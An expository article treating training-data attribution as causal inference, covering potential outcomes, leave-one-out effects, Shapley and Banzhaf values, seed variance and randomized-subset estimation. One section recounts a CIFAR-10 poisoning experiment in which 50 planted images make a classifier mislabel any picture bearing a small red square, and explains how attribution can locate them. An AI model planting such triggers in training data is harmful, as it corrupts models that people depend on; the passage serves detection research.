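# Training-data attribution as causal inference: estimating what training examples do to a model

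## The training set as a treatment

Training-data attribution studies which training examples are responsible for what a machine-learning model does. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, such as labelled photographs or passages of text. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes attribution as quantifying what a subset of the training data contributes to the model's behaviour on a chosen test input. The paper's natural "ground truth" for this contribution is the change in the model's error on that input after removing the subset and retraining under the same procedure.

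Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on 50,000 photographs of animals, and it labels a new photograph of a fox "dog". The developer searches the training set and finds two nearly identical pictures of a fox on a lawn, both mistakenly labelled "dog" by an annotator. These pictures are plausible causes of the error, but the classifier might make the same error without them, perhaps because the training set contains hundreds of reddish dogs and hardly any foxes. The claim that the two pictures caused the error is therefore a claim about a model that nobody has trained, the one that the same procedure would have produced from the other 49,998 photographs.

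### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write claims of this kind in a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in a 1923 Polish paper on crop trials, available in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. He imagined a field of equal plots and several crop varieties, and wrote down the unknown yield that each variety would produce if sown on each plot. Since a plot takes only one variety, the experimenter learns only one of its yields. Neyman represented this restriction with one urn per variety, each holding one ball per plot. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes that plot's balls from all the others.

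Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, extended the idea to studies without random assignment. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the simplified version that most later work cites. A unit is the thing under study, such as a patient. A treatment is one of two or more conditions the unit could have been exposed to, and the outcome is something measured afterwards. Each unit has one potential outcome per condition, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and the individual effect is the difference Y(1) − Y(0).

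Holland concluded that an effect is always relative to an alternative. The claim "this photograph caused the error" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the alternative, which could be no photograph, the same photograph with the right label, or a different photograph. He also recommended measuring the effects of causes rather than looking for the causes of effects. The developer with the misclassified fox starts from an effect and wants its causes, which potential outcomes don't give directly. They give the effect of each candidate the developer thinks to vary, and the developer has to infer the causes from those effects.

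Nobody ever observes both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same unit, which Holland named the fundamental problem of causal inference. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) illustrates it with a patient called Zeus, who has a heart transplant and dies on the fifth day. No further data on Zeus can show whether he would have lived without the operation. Medical researchers therefore compare groups of patients and estimate an average effect instead.

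### The notation applied to training

The target output, f(S, seed), is the single number whose causes the analyst wants to know. For the fox photograph, it could be the margin, the classifier's score for "dog" minus its score for "fox", which is positive when the classifier is wrong. S is the training set, and the seed stands for the random choices within a run, mainly the initial parameters and the order of the shuffled data. Everything else, including the architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, belongs to the training procedure and stays fixed. A different optimizer would make f a different function. Each value f(S, seed) is a potential outcome, whether or not anyone trains a model on that set with that seed.

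The effect of an example z is then

f(S with z, seed) − f(S without z, seed).

A positive value means that including z pushes the classifier towards "dog", but sign conventions vary. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) defines influence as the change under an intervention on the example, so when the intervention is removal, a negative influence means the example supports the behaviour. In that paper's scheme, an influence has a definite value only once the analyst has specified the behaviour, the intervention on the example and the counterfactual training process. In the expression above, these are the target output, removal and full retraining.

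Treating the training set S as a treatment assumes that S exists before training starts. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with learners that violate this assumption because their actions affect the data they receive later. If an early example z changes such a learner's actions, removing z also changes the later data, so S without z is not the data the learner would have received.

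### How training differs from medicine

A developer can compute the missing potential outcome by deleting a photograph from the training set and running the same procedure to the end from the same seed. In surgery the missing outcome can't be observed, because a surgeon cannot return a patient to the time before the operation.

This is a very favourable case of what Holland called the scientific solution to the fundamental problem, which is to expose one unit to both conditions in turn. The solution assumes that the response does not depend on when the exposure happens, and that the first exposure does not affect the response to the second. Holland's example is a light switch. Most people would say that they know what flicking it does, but they would be less sure if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. Training runs also come close to meeting both assumptions. The second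 run starts from fresh parameters, so the first does not affect it, and the developer can test stability by training twice on the same S with the same seed and comparing the results. If the results differ, the seed does not control all the randomness, and a small effect may be hard to tell from that noise.

"The same seed" is also ambiguous once the training sets differ. Suppose the training software shuffles the photographs into a list and processes them in batches. Deleting z moves every later photograph up a place, so the later batches contain different pictures. The developer could instead leave z's position empty. Both are reasonable readings of "without z, everything else equal", but they may give different results.

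Measuring one effect takes two training runs. Measuring the leave-one-out effects of all 50,000 photographs takes 50,001 runs, and removing every possible pair takes about 1.25 billion more. Even for an image classifier, it is infeasible to go beyond single removals this way, and for a large language model a handful of retrainings may already be too many. Much of the field consists of methods that need less computation, such as retraining on random subsets and averaging the results, or approximating the retrained model without training it.

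The advantage is also limited to people who control the training. In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), Even, Berenfeld and colleagues point out that an outside evaluator of a commercial language model typically cannot retrain it, because the company withholds information about the data or the algorithm. Like Zeus's doctors, that evaluator can observe only one of the potential outcomes.

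### Two choices of unit

So far the unit has been a training run. The treatment is the run's whole assignment, a list of n switches showing whether each example is included, and the outcome is one target output. There are 2^n possible assignments, so each seed has 2^n potential outcomes. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same setup in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, but their switches are stages of development, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. They ask what one particular model would do if the parameter updates from one stage had never happened.

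Other researchers make the example the unit. Even and colleagues do so to study membership inference attacks, which try to tell from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. Each record's treatment is its inclusion in or exclusion from the training data, and its outcome is the attack's score for that record. They define memorization as the causal effect of inclusion on the score. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar set-up for language models, where the outcome is the log-likelihood that the model gives to a passage and the treatment also includes the training step at which the passage was used.

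| | Run as unit | Example as unit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | one training run | one training example |
| Treatment | the full assignment of n switches | that example's own switch |
| Outcome | the target output, on any input | the model's output on that same example |
| Outcomes from one run | one per target | one for each example |
| Redundant examples appear as | interaction | interference |

"The effect of including an example" can refer to two different quantities, which are easy to confuse. One is the average amount by which including a photograph in the training set raises the classifier's score for that photograph's own label. This is a population average effect with the example as unit, and it measures how strongly the classifier retains its training data. It doesn't show which photographs made the classifier call the fox a dog, because that would require measuring the effect on the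 new fox photograph.

When the example is the unit, one training run yields 50,000 outcomes, but these provide less evidence than 50,000 separate runs would because they all come from a single set of trained parameters.

### Redundancy under each framing

The two lawn pictures show how the framings fit together. The following invented numbers give the margin for "dog" on the new fox photograph.

| Lawn pictures in the training set | Margin for "dog" on the new fox |
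|---|---|
| neither | −2.0 |
| only the first | +1.0 |
| only the second | +1.0 |
| both | +1.2 |

Each picture has an effect of 3.0 when added to a training set that contains neither. Adding both has an effect of 3.2, not 6.0, so the interaction is −2.8. When the training run is the unit, this is ordinary for an experiment with two treatments, since the effect of including one picture can depend on whether the other is included. The leave-one-out effects are misleading here, because removing either picture from the full set changes the margin by only 0.2 and leaves the classifier wrong, while removing both corrects the error. A developer who tested only one removal at a time would wrongly conclude that neither picture contributes to the error.

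The unit could instead be the first lawn picture, with the classifier's margin for "dog" on that picture as its outcome. Suppose this margin is −3 when neither picture is in the training set and +3.5 when only the second is. The first picture is untreated in both cases, but its outcome differs by 6.5 because the classifier has learned the wrong label from the nearly identical second picture. The first picture therefore has no single outcome without the treatment. Statisticians call it interference when one unit's outcome depends on another unit's treatment.

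Even and colleagues handle this by writing each example's outcome as a function of the entire assignment. This function is f(S, seed) with the example itself as the test input, so the two framings use the same potential outcomes but differ in what they count as a separate observation. Redundancy produces both interference and interaction, but interference is the broader notion. If the second picture raised the first one's margin by the same amount whether or not the first was in the training set, there would be interference but no interaction.

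The no-interference assumption is half of the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) states SUTVA as the requirement that the treatment come in only one version and that no unit's outcome depend on another unit's treatment. Vaccines are the standard counterexample, since a person's risk of infection depends on who else has been vaccinated. If the unit is the example, all examples in a run share one model, so including any one of them can in principle affect the outcomes of all the others, and an analyst who tests many examples in a single run has to account for this interference. If the unit is the run, the no-interference assumption usually holds, but it can fail if, for example, the developer tunes the learning rate of later runs on the results of earlier ones. The one-version requirement needs attention with either choice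 of unit, because "included" and "left out" have to mean the same thing every time, as the gap in the shuffled list showed.

### Confounding, overlap and identifiability

Confounding arises when a common cause of inclusion and outcome makes their association differ from the causal effect. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job-training course that attracts motivated people, who would have found work more easily anyway. In training data, publication date is often a confounder. According to Even and colleagues, many tests of memorization in language models compare documents from before the training cutoff with documents from after it, and the two groups differ in topic and style as well as in whether the model was trained on them. If inclusion raised every document's score by 2 points, and the older documents would have scored 5 points higher without it, the raw gap between the groups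 would be 7 points.

Overlap requires that every unit could have been included or left out. It fails for documents written after the cutoff and for any source that the developer puts into every run. Comparing those runs cannot reveal the source's effect, because none of them leaves it out.

An effect is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Lesci and colleagues make identification the second of three steps in a causal analysis. The analyst first defines the estimand, then states the assumptions under which observable data determine it, and only then chooses an estimator. If the effect is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not help. For example, if every run includes both lawn pictures or neither, a million runs will give a precise estimate of their joint effect of 3.2 but will not show what either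 would do alone.

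## Stating which effect is wanted

"The effect of example z" can mean several different quantities, even if we know every potential outcome. For example, suppose the full training set has three examples, a, a′ and b, where a′ is an exact duplicate of a. The target output is the sum of 1 if the model is trained on at least one of the two copies and 0.5 if it is trained on b. The seed has no effect.

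| Quantity | For a | For b |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drop in the output from removing both copies | 1, jointly with a′ | – |
| Average effect at inclusion probability p | 1 − p | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training on the full set gives an output of 1.5. Removing a leaves the output at 1.5 because its copy, a′, remains, so the leave-one-out effect of a is 0. Removing both copies leaves only b and lowers the output by 1, to 0.5.

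To find the average effect, the experimenter includes each of the other examples with probability p, then compares the outputs with and without a. Adding a raises the output by 1 if a′ is absent and doesn't change it if a′ is present, so the average effect is 1 − p.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The players join in a random order, and each receives the amount their joining adds to the winnings. In half of all orders, a joins before a′ and receives 1, and in the other half it receives 0.

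All of these numbers are exact, but whether a matters more than b depends on which effect is measured. The leave-one-out effect is larger for b. At p = 0.25, the average effect is larger for a, at 0.75 compared with 0.5 for b, but at p = 0.75 the average effect of a is only 0.25, while b's is still 0.5.

### The average marginal effect

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, define the average marginal effect, or AME, of an example z as

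AME(z) = E[ f(S with z) − f(S) ],

where S is a random subset of the other n − 1 examples. To draw S, the experimenter first draws an inclusion probability p from a chosen distribution P, then includes each of the other examples independently with probability p. The AME therefore depends on P as well as on z. If P always gives the same p, the AME of a in the table is 1 − p. (Lin and colleagues estimate the AMEs of all examples together, by regression on the results of many training runs.)

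If P is uniform between 0 and 1, the AME equals the Shapley value. The Shapley value is also an average of f(S with z) − f(S) over subsets S of the other examples, in which a subset of size k has weight

(1/n) × 1/C(n−1, k),

where C(n−1, k) is the number of subsets of that size. In other words, every size from 0 to n − 1 gets the same total weight, and all subsets of one size share it equally. It remains to show that a uniform p produces the same weights.

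1. For a fixed p, the size of S follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of size k is C(n−1, k) p^k (1−p)^(n−1−k).
2. With p uniform, the overall probability of size k is C(n−1, k) times the integral of p^k (1−p)^(n−1−k) from 0 to 1. That integral is a standard one, equal to k!(n−1−k)!/n!.
3. Since C(n−1, k) = (n−1)!/(k!(n−1−k)!), the product is (n−1)!/n! = 1/n. All n sizes are equally likely.
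4. Whatever p is, two subsets of the same size have the same probability. Each subset of size k therefore has probability (1/n) × 1/C(n−1, k), which is its Shapley weight.

We can also see this without the integral by giving each of the other examples a random number between 0 and 1, drawing p in the same way, and letting S contain the examples whose numbers fall below p. Since p is equally likely to take any of the n ranks, S is equally likely to have any size from 0 to n − 1. Sorting the numbers also puts the examples in a random order, with z joining at p's place, as in the game.

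In the three-example set, S has size 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each. The average effect of adding a is 1 at size 0, 0.5 at size 1 (where S contains either a′ or b) and 0 at size 2. The mean of these is 0.5, as in the table.

### Other averaging rules

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. One of them, efficiency, requires the values of all examples to add up to the output of the full training set (taking the output of the empty set as zero). The Shapley values in the table do add up to 1.5. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) argues that machine learning can do without efficiency, since multiplying every value by a constant breaks the axiom but leaves the ranking of examples unchanged. This is a fair point when the goal is to find bad data, but less so when the goal is to divide a fixed sum of money among data providers.

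Without efficiency, the three remaining axioms allow a family of rules called semivalues. A semivalue averages the effect of adding z over subsets of each size, then takes a weighted average across the sizes. The leave-one-out effect is the semivalue that puts all the weight on the largest size. Kwon and Zou propose Beta(α, β)-Shapley, which amounts to drawing p from a beta distribution. In the three-example set it gives a the value α/(α + β). Beta(1, 1) is the ordinary Shapley value, Beta(4, 1) puts more weight on small subsets and gives 0.8, and Beta(1, 4) puts more weight on large ones and gives 0.2. As β grows with α fixed at 1, the value approaches the leave-one-out effect of 0. The order of the parameters needs checking in any implementation, because Lin and colleagues describe the rule as drawing p from Beta(α, β), but Kwon and Zou's formula for the weights corresponds to drawing it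 from Beta(β, α).

The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, which is the AME at p = 1/2. It also assigns 0.5 to *a*, but only because there are two copies. With ten copies, each would have a Shapley value of 1/10 and a Banzhaf value of 1/2⁹, or about 0.002. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) recommends the Banzhaf value for its stability. The paper proves that, of all semivalues, it tolerates the largest worst-case error in the measured outputs before two clearly distinguishable examples can swap places in the ranking. This is a good reason to prefer it when the outputs are noisy and only the ranking matters, but it doesn't make p = 1/2 the right setting for a particular question.

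### Why average over subset sizes

Lin and colleagues motivate the AME with a poisoning experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small labelled training images. They planted 50 poisoned images to make the classifier give a wrong label of their choosing to any picture with a small red square. They then trained models on random subsets of different sizes and recorded the score for that label on a test image with the red square. Removing up to half of the training data at random did not change this score. Among smaller subsets, the score rose from about 0 to about 1 as the subset grew from 10% to 50% of the data.

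A random half of the data contains about 25 of the 50 poisoned images, which was evidently enough to cause the error. Each poisoned image therefore has a leave-one-out effect close to zero in the full training set, and removing images one at a time would not reveal the cause of the error, just as it did not with the two lawn pictures.

The poisoned images do have visible effects on smaller subsets, but Lin and colleagues could not know the relevant sizes in advance, and a different attack or test image might have a different range. They therefore draw p from a grid of values instead of relying on one. At p = 1/2, nearly all random subsets drawn from 50,000 images contain within about 300 of 25,000 images, so the Banzhaf value would depend on what happens at the edge of the flat region. Averaging over sizes does dilute the effect. If the 50 poisoned images shared the whole rise in the score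 equally, each would have a Shapley value of only 0.02.

Kwon and Zou favour measuring an example's effect on small subsets. They took sets of 200 examples, flipped the labels of a random 10%, and compared the average effects of mislabelled and correctly labelled examples at each subset size. The averages differed clearly on small subsets, but above about 150 examples their confidence bands overlapped in every dataset. Small subsets therefore make wrong labels easier to find. However, effects measured this way are a poorer guide to a model trained on everything, where an example's effect may be much smaller or even have the opposite sign.

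### One run or the average over seeds

The formula for the AME does not include the random seed, and Lin and colleagues treat differences between runs on the same data as noise. An analyst could also hold the seed fixed and estimate the effect on one model.

Suppose that removing both mislabelled lawn pictures lowers the fox's margin for "dog" by 3.2 when training uses the deployed classifier's seed, but by only 1.5 on average over many seeds. A developer who wants to explain the deployed classifier's mistake needs the 3.2. For deciding whether to drop the pictures before the next training run, which will have a new seed, the 1.5 is the better guide.

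Lesci and colleagues draw this distinction for memorization in language models. They use the term architectural counterfactual memorisation for the effect of training on a passage on the model's prediction of that passage, averaged over initial parameters and data orders. They object that this average describes an architecture rather than any particular model, and that averaging over data orders hides the step at which the model trained on the passage. Their own method works on a single model but yields only averages over batches of passages, whereas researchers can estimate the architectural effect for individual passages by training many models with and without each passage.

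Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call the fixed-seed problem single-model data attribution. They split the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ for a given training set into two terms:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

The expectation and variance are taken over seeds. A better method can shrink only the (f̂ − E[f])² term, because Var(f) does not depend on f̂. If the seed is fixed, Var(f) is zero and perfect prediction is possible in principle. A method that predicted every model perfectly would also give the average if repeated over many seeds, but the average is not enough to predict any one model.

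MAGIC computes how a small change in each example's weight would affect the output of one particular training run, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of removing examples. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by dropping random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retraining with the same seed. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, against 0.25 for existing methods. Part of this gap may exist because methods designed to estimate the average effect over seeds were scored on one seed. Each test input takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to estimate the same effects for many test inputs at once.

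The choice between one seed and an average over seeds can matter a great deal. Wang and Jia estimated the values of CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in their seeds, with test accuracy as the target output. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out effects and 0.038 for Shapley values, so one run's ranking was almost useless for predicting another's. The fixed-seed effects themselves may differ less than this, because one image hardly changes the overall accuracy, and noise in the two models being compared could hide a small effect that is stable across seeds. Wang and Jia suggest estimating the expected accuracy over training randomness, which they note takes a lot of compute because every subset needs several runs.

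*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes similar instability in online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task. In three runs with identical settings, the strength of the learned behaviour on 20 probes was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. An attribution score based on magnitude alone beat chance in the first and third runs, and a score based on direction beat chance in the second and third. In this setting, a new seed also changes the training data, because the model makes different attempts.

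Averaging over seeds is only one option. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) also considers effects on the spread of outputs. *f-INE* (2025) treats an example's influence as how easily the distribution over training runs with the example can be distinguished from the distribution over runs without it.

### What "left out" means

A developer can leave an example out of training in several ways, and the differences between them grow with the amount of data removed. Suppose the fox classifier trains for 10 passes over 50,000 photographs in batches of 500, which makes 1,000 steps. If the developer removes one photograph, training still takes 1,000 steps, and one batch in each pass is a photograph short. Removing a random half of the photographs cuts 10 passes to 500 steps, so a change in the output could come from the missing photographs or from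 the shorter training.

The developer could keep the 1,000 steps by making 20 passes over the remaining half. The classifier then trains on each remaining photograph twice as often and may memorize it better. Replacing the removed photographs with new ones preserves both the number of steps and the number of repeats, but the comparison then measures the effect of having the old photographs instead of the new ones. All of these procedures are valid versions of the treatment, but an analysis that mixes them violates the one-version requirement in SUTVA.

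Ilyas and Engstrom give every example a weight that multiplies its contribution to the update, and they remove an example by setting its weight to zero. The batches, their order and the number of steps all stay the same. This matches the option of leaving an empty position in the shuffled list of photographs.

Computational shortcuts can also change the treatment. To save time, Lin and colleagues sometimes start from the model trained on all the data and fine-tune it on each random subset, and their largest experiments use only this procedure. A "left out" example is then one that the starting model was trained on but the fine-tuning omitted, so the comparison would miss any lasting effect of the earlier training. Ilyas and Engstrom describe a related workaround for training procedures that respond too erratically to small changes in the weights. They train the model for a few hundred steps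 and treat the result as the starting point, which ignores the effects of the data in those steps.

### Removing an example, an occurrence or a stage

Training the classifier for 10 passes over the data uses each photograph 10 times. Removing the photograph removes all 10 uses, but a developer may want to know the effect of just one. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) define a trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. This effect is the change in the final model's loss on a test example when one training example is left out of one step. The initial parameters, batches and number of steps are otherwise the same.

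Under this definition, two identical examples can have different effects because the model is in a different state when it trains on each one. The usual influence function, a formula that approximates leave-one-out effects from the final model, gives them the same score wherever they occur in training. Wang, Song and colleagues give the example of an early passage about quantum computing. It keeps less of its influence if many similar passages follow than if few do, because the model can learn the same content from the later ones.

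Training on the same photograph 10 times creates the same kind of redundancy within a single example. Removing any one occurrence could have almost no effect, even if removing all 10 would have a large one. The effect of one occurrence is useful for deciding when to show the model a photograph, but when someone asks a company to delete a photograph, the relevant effect is that of removing all 10.

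At the other extreme, Zhang and colleagues remove a whole stage of development. They define removal as leaving the model's parameters and the optimizer's record of earlier updates unchanged during the skipped steps. When they checked their estimates by retraining, they skipped stages in two ways. For stages consisting of a few inserted or mislabelled batches, they kept the learning-rate schedule running through the gap. For full stages with a different kind of data, they started the next stage from the checkpoint before the gap, with a fresh optimizer and a restarted schedule. These two methods can produce later updates of different sizes even with the same data, so the measured effect of the stage can also differ.

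A stage also includes training settings, such as the learning rate, as well as data. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value from step 30, and the estimated effects of the later steps fell. An auditor who finds that fine-tuning caused a harmful behaviour has not yet shown that the fine-tuning examples caused it, since the same examples might have had much less effect at a lower learning rate. To attribute the behaviour to the examples, the auditor would have to change the data and keep the rest of the stage the same.

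Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of a training stage by adding up the estimated effects of its steps. Redundancy is a problem here too, because the sum can miss the joint effect of steps from which the model learned the same thing. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the correlations between their estimates and the results of retraining were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 for the three stages. The estimates are therefore informative about which test images a stage affects, though only moderately so for the earliest stage.

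### Leave-one-out effects or averages

The leave-one-out effect is the natural choice when someone may actually delete the example. If a photographer withdraws one picture and the company retrains on everything else, the leave-one-out effect is the resulting change. It doesn't depend on an inclusion probability or on hypothetical models trained on half the data. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes it as the oldest measure of influence and traces it to the "case deletion diagnostics" of the statisticians Cook and Weisberg.

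The weakness of leave-one-out effects appears as soon as a second example is removed. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) compares ways of ranking the training examples of models that combine many small decision trees. For a single deletion, exact leave-one-out effects beat every other method, as expected. But on average, removing the top two examples in the leave-one-out ranking changed the test loss less than removing only the top one. The ranking is based on removing each example alone from the full training set, but the second example is removed from a set that is already missing the first.

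*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) raises a more basic objection to leave-one-out effects. Suppose a model correctly predicts a test example that is a copy of a training example. The paper argues that the training copy should count as the most influential example, yet its leave-one-out effect may be small because removing it may barely move the model's decision boundary. The paper concludes that leave-one-out is not a gold standard. A defender can reply that the small effect is correct because the prediction doesn't depend on that copy. The objection is stronger when leave-one-out effects are used to find out where a model could have learned something, rather than what deleting one example would do.

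Averages are better for that search because they include training sets without the redundant examples. They also suit a developer who expects to train on varying selections of similar data. But an average at p = 1/2 describes models trained on about half the data, and few people are interested in those models for their own sake. A statement of the effect should therefore include the baseline. *Datamodels* (2022) reports predictions for comparisons with both the full training set and a random half of it.

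Someone investigating a suspected poisoning could use both quantities, first ranking images by their average effects and then removing the highest-ranked images together from the full training set. For the misclassified fox, a full statement of the effect tested in the second step might be the change in the deployed classifier's margin for "dog" on the new photograph if both lawn pictures had been given zero weight in all 10 passes, with the other 49,998 photographs, the batches, the number of steps and the seed unchanged.

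## Randomizing inclusion and comparing runs

Nobody can train on every possible subset of the data, but a random sample of subsets is enough to estimate an average effect. The developer of the fox classifier chooses an inclusion probability p, say one half, and flips a coin for each of the 50,000 photographs. Those that come up heads form the training set for one run. The developer trains a model on them, records the margin for "dog" on the new fox photograph, and starts again with fresh coin flips until there are m models. The estimate for a photograph z is then

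(mean output of the runs with z) − (mean output of the runs without z).

Statisticians call this a difference in means. We can estimate the effect of the first lawn picture using the margins from the earlier table. The second lawn picture is in about half the runs in each group, so the margin averages (1.0 + 1.2)/2 = 1.1 in runs with the first picture and (−2.0 + 1.0)/2 = −0.5 in runs without it. The estimate is 1.6, halfway between the effect of 3.0 when the second picture is absent and 0.2 when it is present.

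### Why the estimate is unbiased

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the estimand. The proof of unbiasedness is short when independent coin flips decide which examples are included.

1. Write the output of a run as f(A, R, seed), where A is 1 if the run includes z and 0 otherwise, and R is the set of other included examples.
2. Since z has its own coin, A is independent of R and of the seed. The runs with z therefore have the same distribution of R and seeds as the runs without it.
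3. The expected output is E[f(1, R, seed)] for a run with z and E[f(0, R, seed)] for a run without it, with both expectations over that one distribution.
4. Each group's mean has the same expectation as a single run in the group, however many runs the group contains. The expected difference is E[f(1, R, seed) − f(0, R, seed)], which is the average effect of z at inclusion probability p.

(The estimate doesn't exist if all the runs include z or none do. With 20 runs and p = 1/2, the chance of this is about two in a million.)

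The proof doesn't assume that effects add up, so redundancy between the lawn pictures causes no bias. It does require the comparison to include every run. If the developer discards runs that fail to converge, and z makes failure more likely, the remaining runs are no longer a fair comparison.

### One set of runs for every example and target

Each run randomly includes or leaves out each of the 50,000 photographs, so for every photograph the run belongs to one of two groups. The developer computes a difference for each photograph by splitting the same m outputs into that photograph's two groups. This is a factorial experiment, in which the experimenter varies many treatments together. The other photographs make the outputs vary more, but they don't bias the estimate for z because they are equally common in both groups on average.

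Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculate in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that training on random subsets takes far fewer runs than leaving out one example at a time. Estimating n leave-one-out effects, each with a standard deviation of s, takes on the order of n/s² runs, which is millions for 50,000 examples and s = 0.1. Random subsets take on the order of 1/s² runs, or about a hundred, but they estimate each example's average effect across subsets instead.

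New targets take even less computation, because the developer only has to evaluate the stored models on another input. Lin and colleagues divide their algorithm into an offline phase, which trains the models, and an online phase, which handles each new question. *Datamodels* used the same 300,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, for all 10,000 test images and all 50,000 training images as targets, which makes 3 billion pairs of example and target. Training one model took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight of them could train all 300,000 in about a week.

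When the same runs are used to estimate effects on different test pictures, the estimates also share errors. A model that happens to give an unusually high score to one picture of a dog is likely to do the same for another. If a training photograph appears to affect both pictures, the evidence is therefore weaker than it would be from two separate experiments.

### How many runs it takes

Let σ be the standard deviation of the output across runs, and assume that it is the same with and without z. About mp runs include z, so their mean has variance σ²/(mp). The mean of the others has variance σ²/(m(1 − p)). Adding the two gives σ²/(m p(1 − p)), and the standard error of the estimate is

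σ / √(m p(1 − p)).

With σ = 1 and p = 0.5, this is 2/√m. It comes to 0.032 for 4,000 runs and 0.0037 for 300,000.

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 standard errors from zero. The standard error must therefore be 0.1/2.80 = 0.0357, which requires m = (2/0.0357)², or about 3,100 runs. Detecting an effect a tenth as large would require a hundred times as many runs.

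This calculation is for one photograph chosen in advance. If the developer tests all 50,000 and none has any effect, a 5% test still flags about 2,500 of them. If instead 50 photographs are poisoned, each with an effect of 0.1, the test flags about 40 of them along with about 2,500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged photographs are poisoned. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 4.89 standard errors and the number of runs needed for 80% power to about 13,100. Methods that control the proportion of false discoveries are less strict.

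Errors also accumulate when someone adds up estimated effects to predict the output of a new subset. Under independent inclusion, the noise in such a prediction has a variance of about nσ²/m. With 50,000 examples and 100,000 runs, that is half the variance of the output itself. *Datamodels* tested predictions of this kind on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 models. Their rank correlation with the true outputs was only 0.053 when the target output was whether the model classified the image correctly, but 0.213 when it was the margin. The margin is the better choice because it also records how close a model came to the other answer. (LASSO, a form of regression that sets most effects to zero, raised the correlation further.)

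### Independent inclusion or a fixed size

Many experimenters draw random subsets of a fixed size, such as 25,000 of 50,000 photographs, instead of flipping a coin for each example. Every run then has the same number of training steps. But including one example makes each of the others slightly less likely to be included. With n examples in total, the inclusions of any two have a correlation of −1/(n − 1), or about −0.00002 for 50,000 photographs.

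The difference in means now compares z with whatever would have taken its place. Including z lowers the chance of including each other example by 1/(n − 1), so if effects add up, the estimate equals the effect of z minus the mean effect of the others. The three-example set from the previous section, with a, its duplicate a′ and b, exaggerates the problem. If every run uses two examples, the output is 1 for a and a′, and 1.5 for either copy with b. The runs with a average 1.25 and the runs without it average 1.5, so the estimate for a is −0.25, even though adding a never lowers the output of any set. Coin flips with p = 2/3 would give the correct average effect of +1/3.

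In a large dataset, the mean effect of the other examples is usually tiny, so subtracting it hardly changes the ranking. In their proof, Feldman and Zhang remove the discrepancy by training half of the models on subsets that are one example smaller and using those models for the "without" mean. In their experiments, they used a single subset size because one example more or less makes practically no difference, and this let every model contribute to both "with" and "without" means.

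A much larger bias arises if p changes from run to run and the analyst ignores this. Suppose half the runs use p = 0.2 and half use p = 0.8. Of the runs that include z, 80% have the higher p, so they contain 68% of the other examples on average, against 32% for the runs without z. The amount of data is then a confounder, and a photograph that has no effect will seem to improve the model. Comparing runs with and without z separately at each p, then averaging the differences, removes this bias. Lin and colleagues remove it by weighting each run by 1/p if it includes the example and by 1/(1 − p) if it doesn't.

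### Choosing the inclusion probability

The standard error is smallest at p = 0.5, where the two groups are equal in size. Matching that precision takes 19% more runs at p = 0.7, 2.8 times as many at 0.9 and 25 times as many at 0.99. But p is also part of the estimand, so an experimenter who cares about the full training set has a reason to choose a higher p despite the extra runs.

The right p depends on how many examples share the effect. As with the poisoned images, a low p is better for revealing the effect of a large group of similar examples. *Datamodels* also describes the opposite case, an unusual picture that depends on only a few training images. Small subsets rarely contain those images, so a high p is better for isolating them.

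At p = 1/2, Feldman and Zhang's estimand is the Banzhaf value, which averages over a uniformly random subset. They say it is closely related to the Shapley value, which they mistakenly describe as the same kind of average, but the two values can be far apart when there are many duplicates.

### Shared or fresh seeds

If each run uses a fresh seed, the difference in means estimates the effect averaged over seeds. Using the same seed for every run removes the seed's contribution to σ, but not the variation due to the other examples. The difference then estimates the effect averaged over subsets for that seed alone.

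For a fixed number of runs, drawing a new subset each time gives a more precise estimate than repeating each subset with several seeds. If the choice of subset contributes variance σ_S², the seed contributes variance σ_R², and each subset gets r runs, the variance of the estimate is proportional to rσ_S² + σ_R². When σ_S² and σ_R² are equal, using five seeds per subset instead of one triples the variance. Repeats still help to measure how much of the variation between runs comes from the seed.

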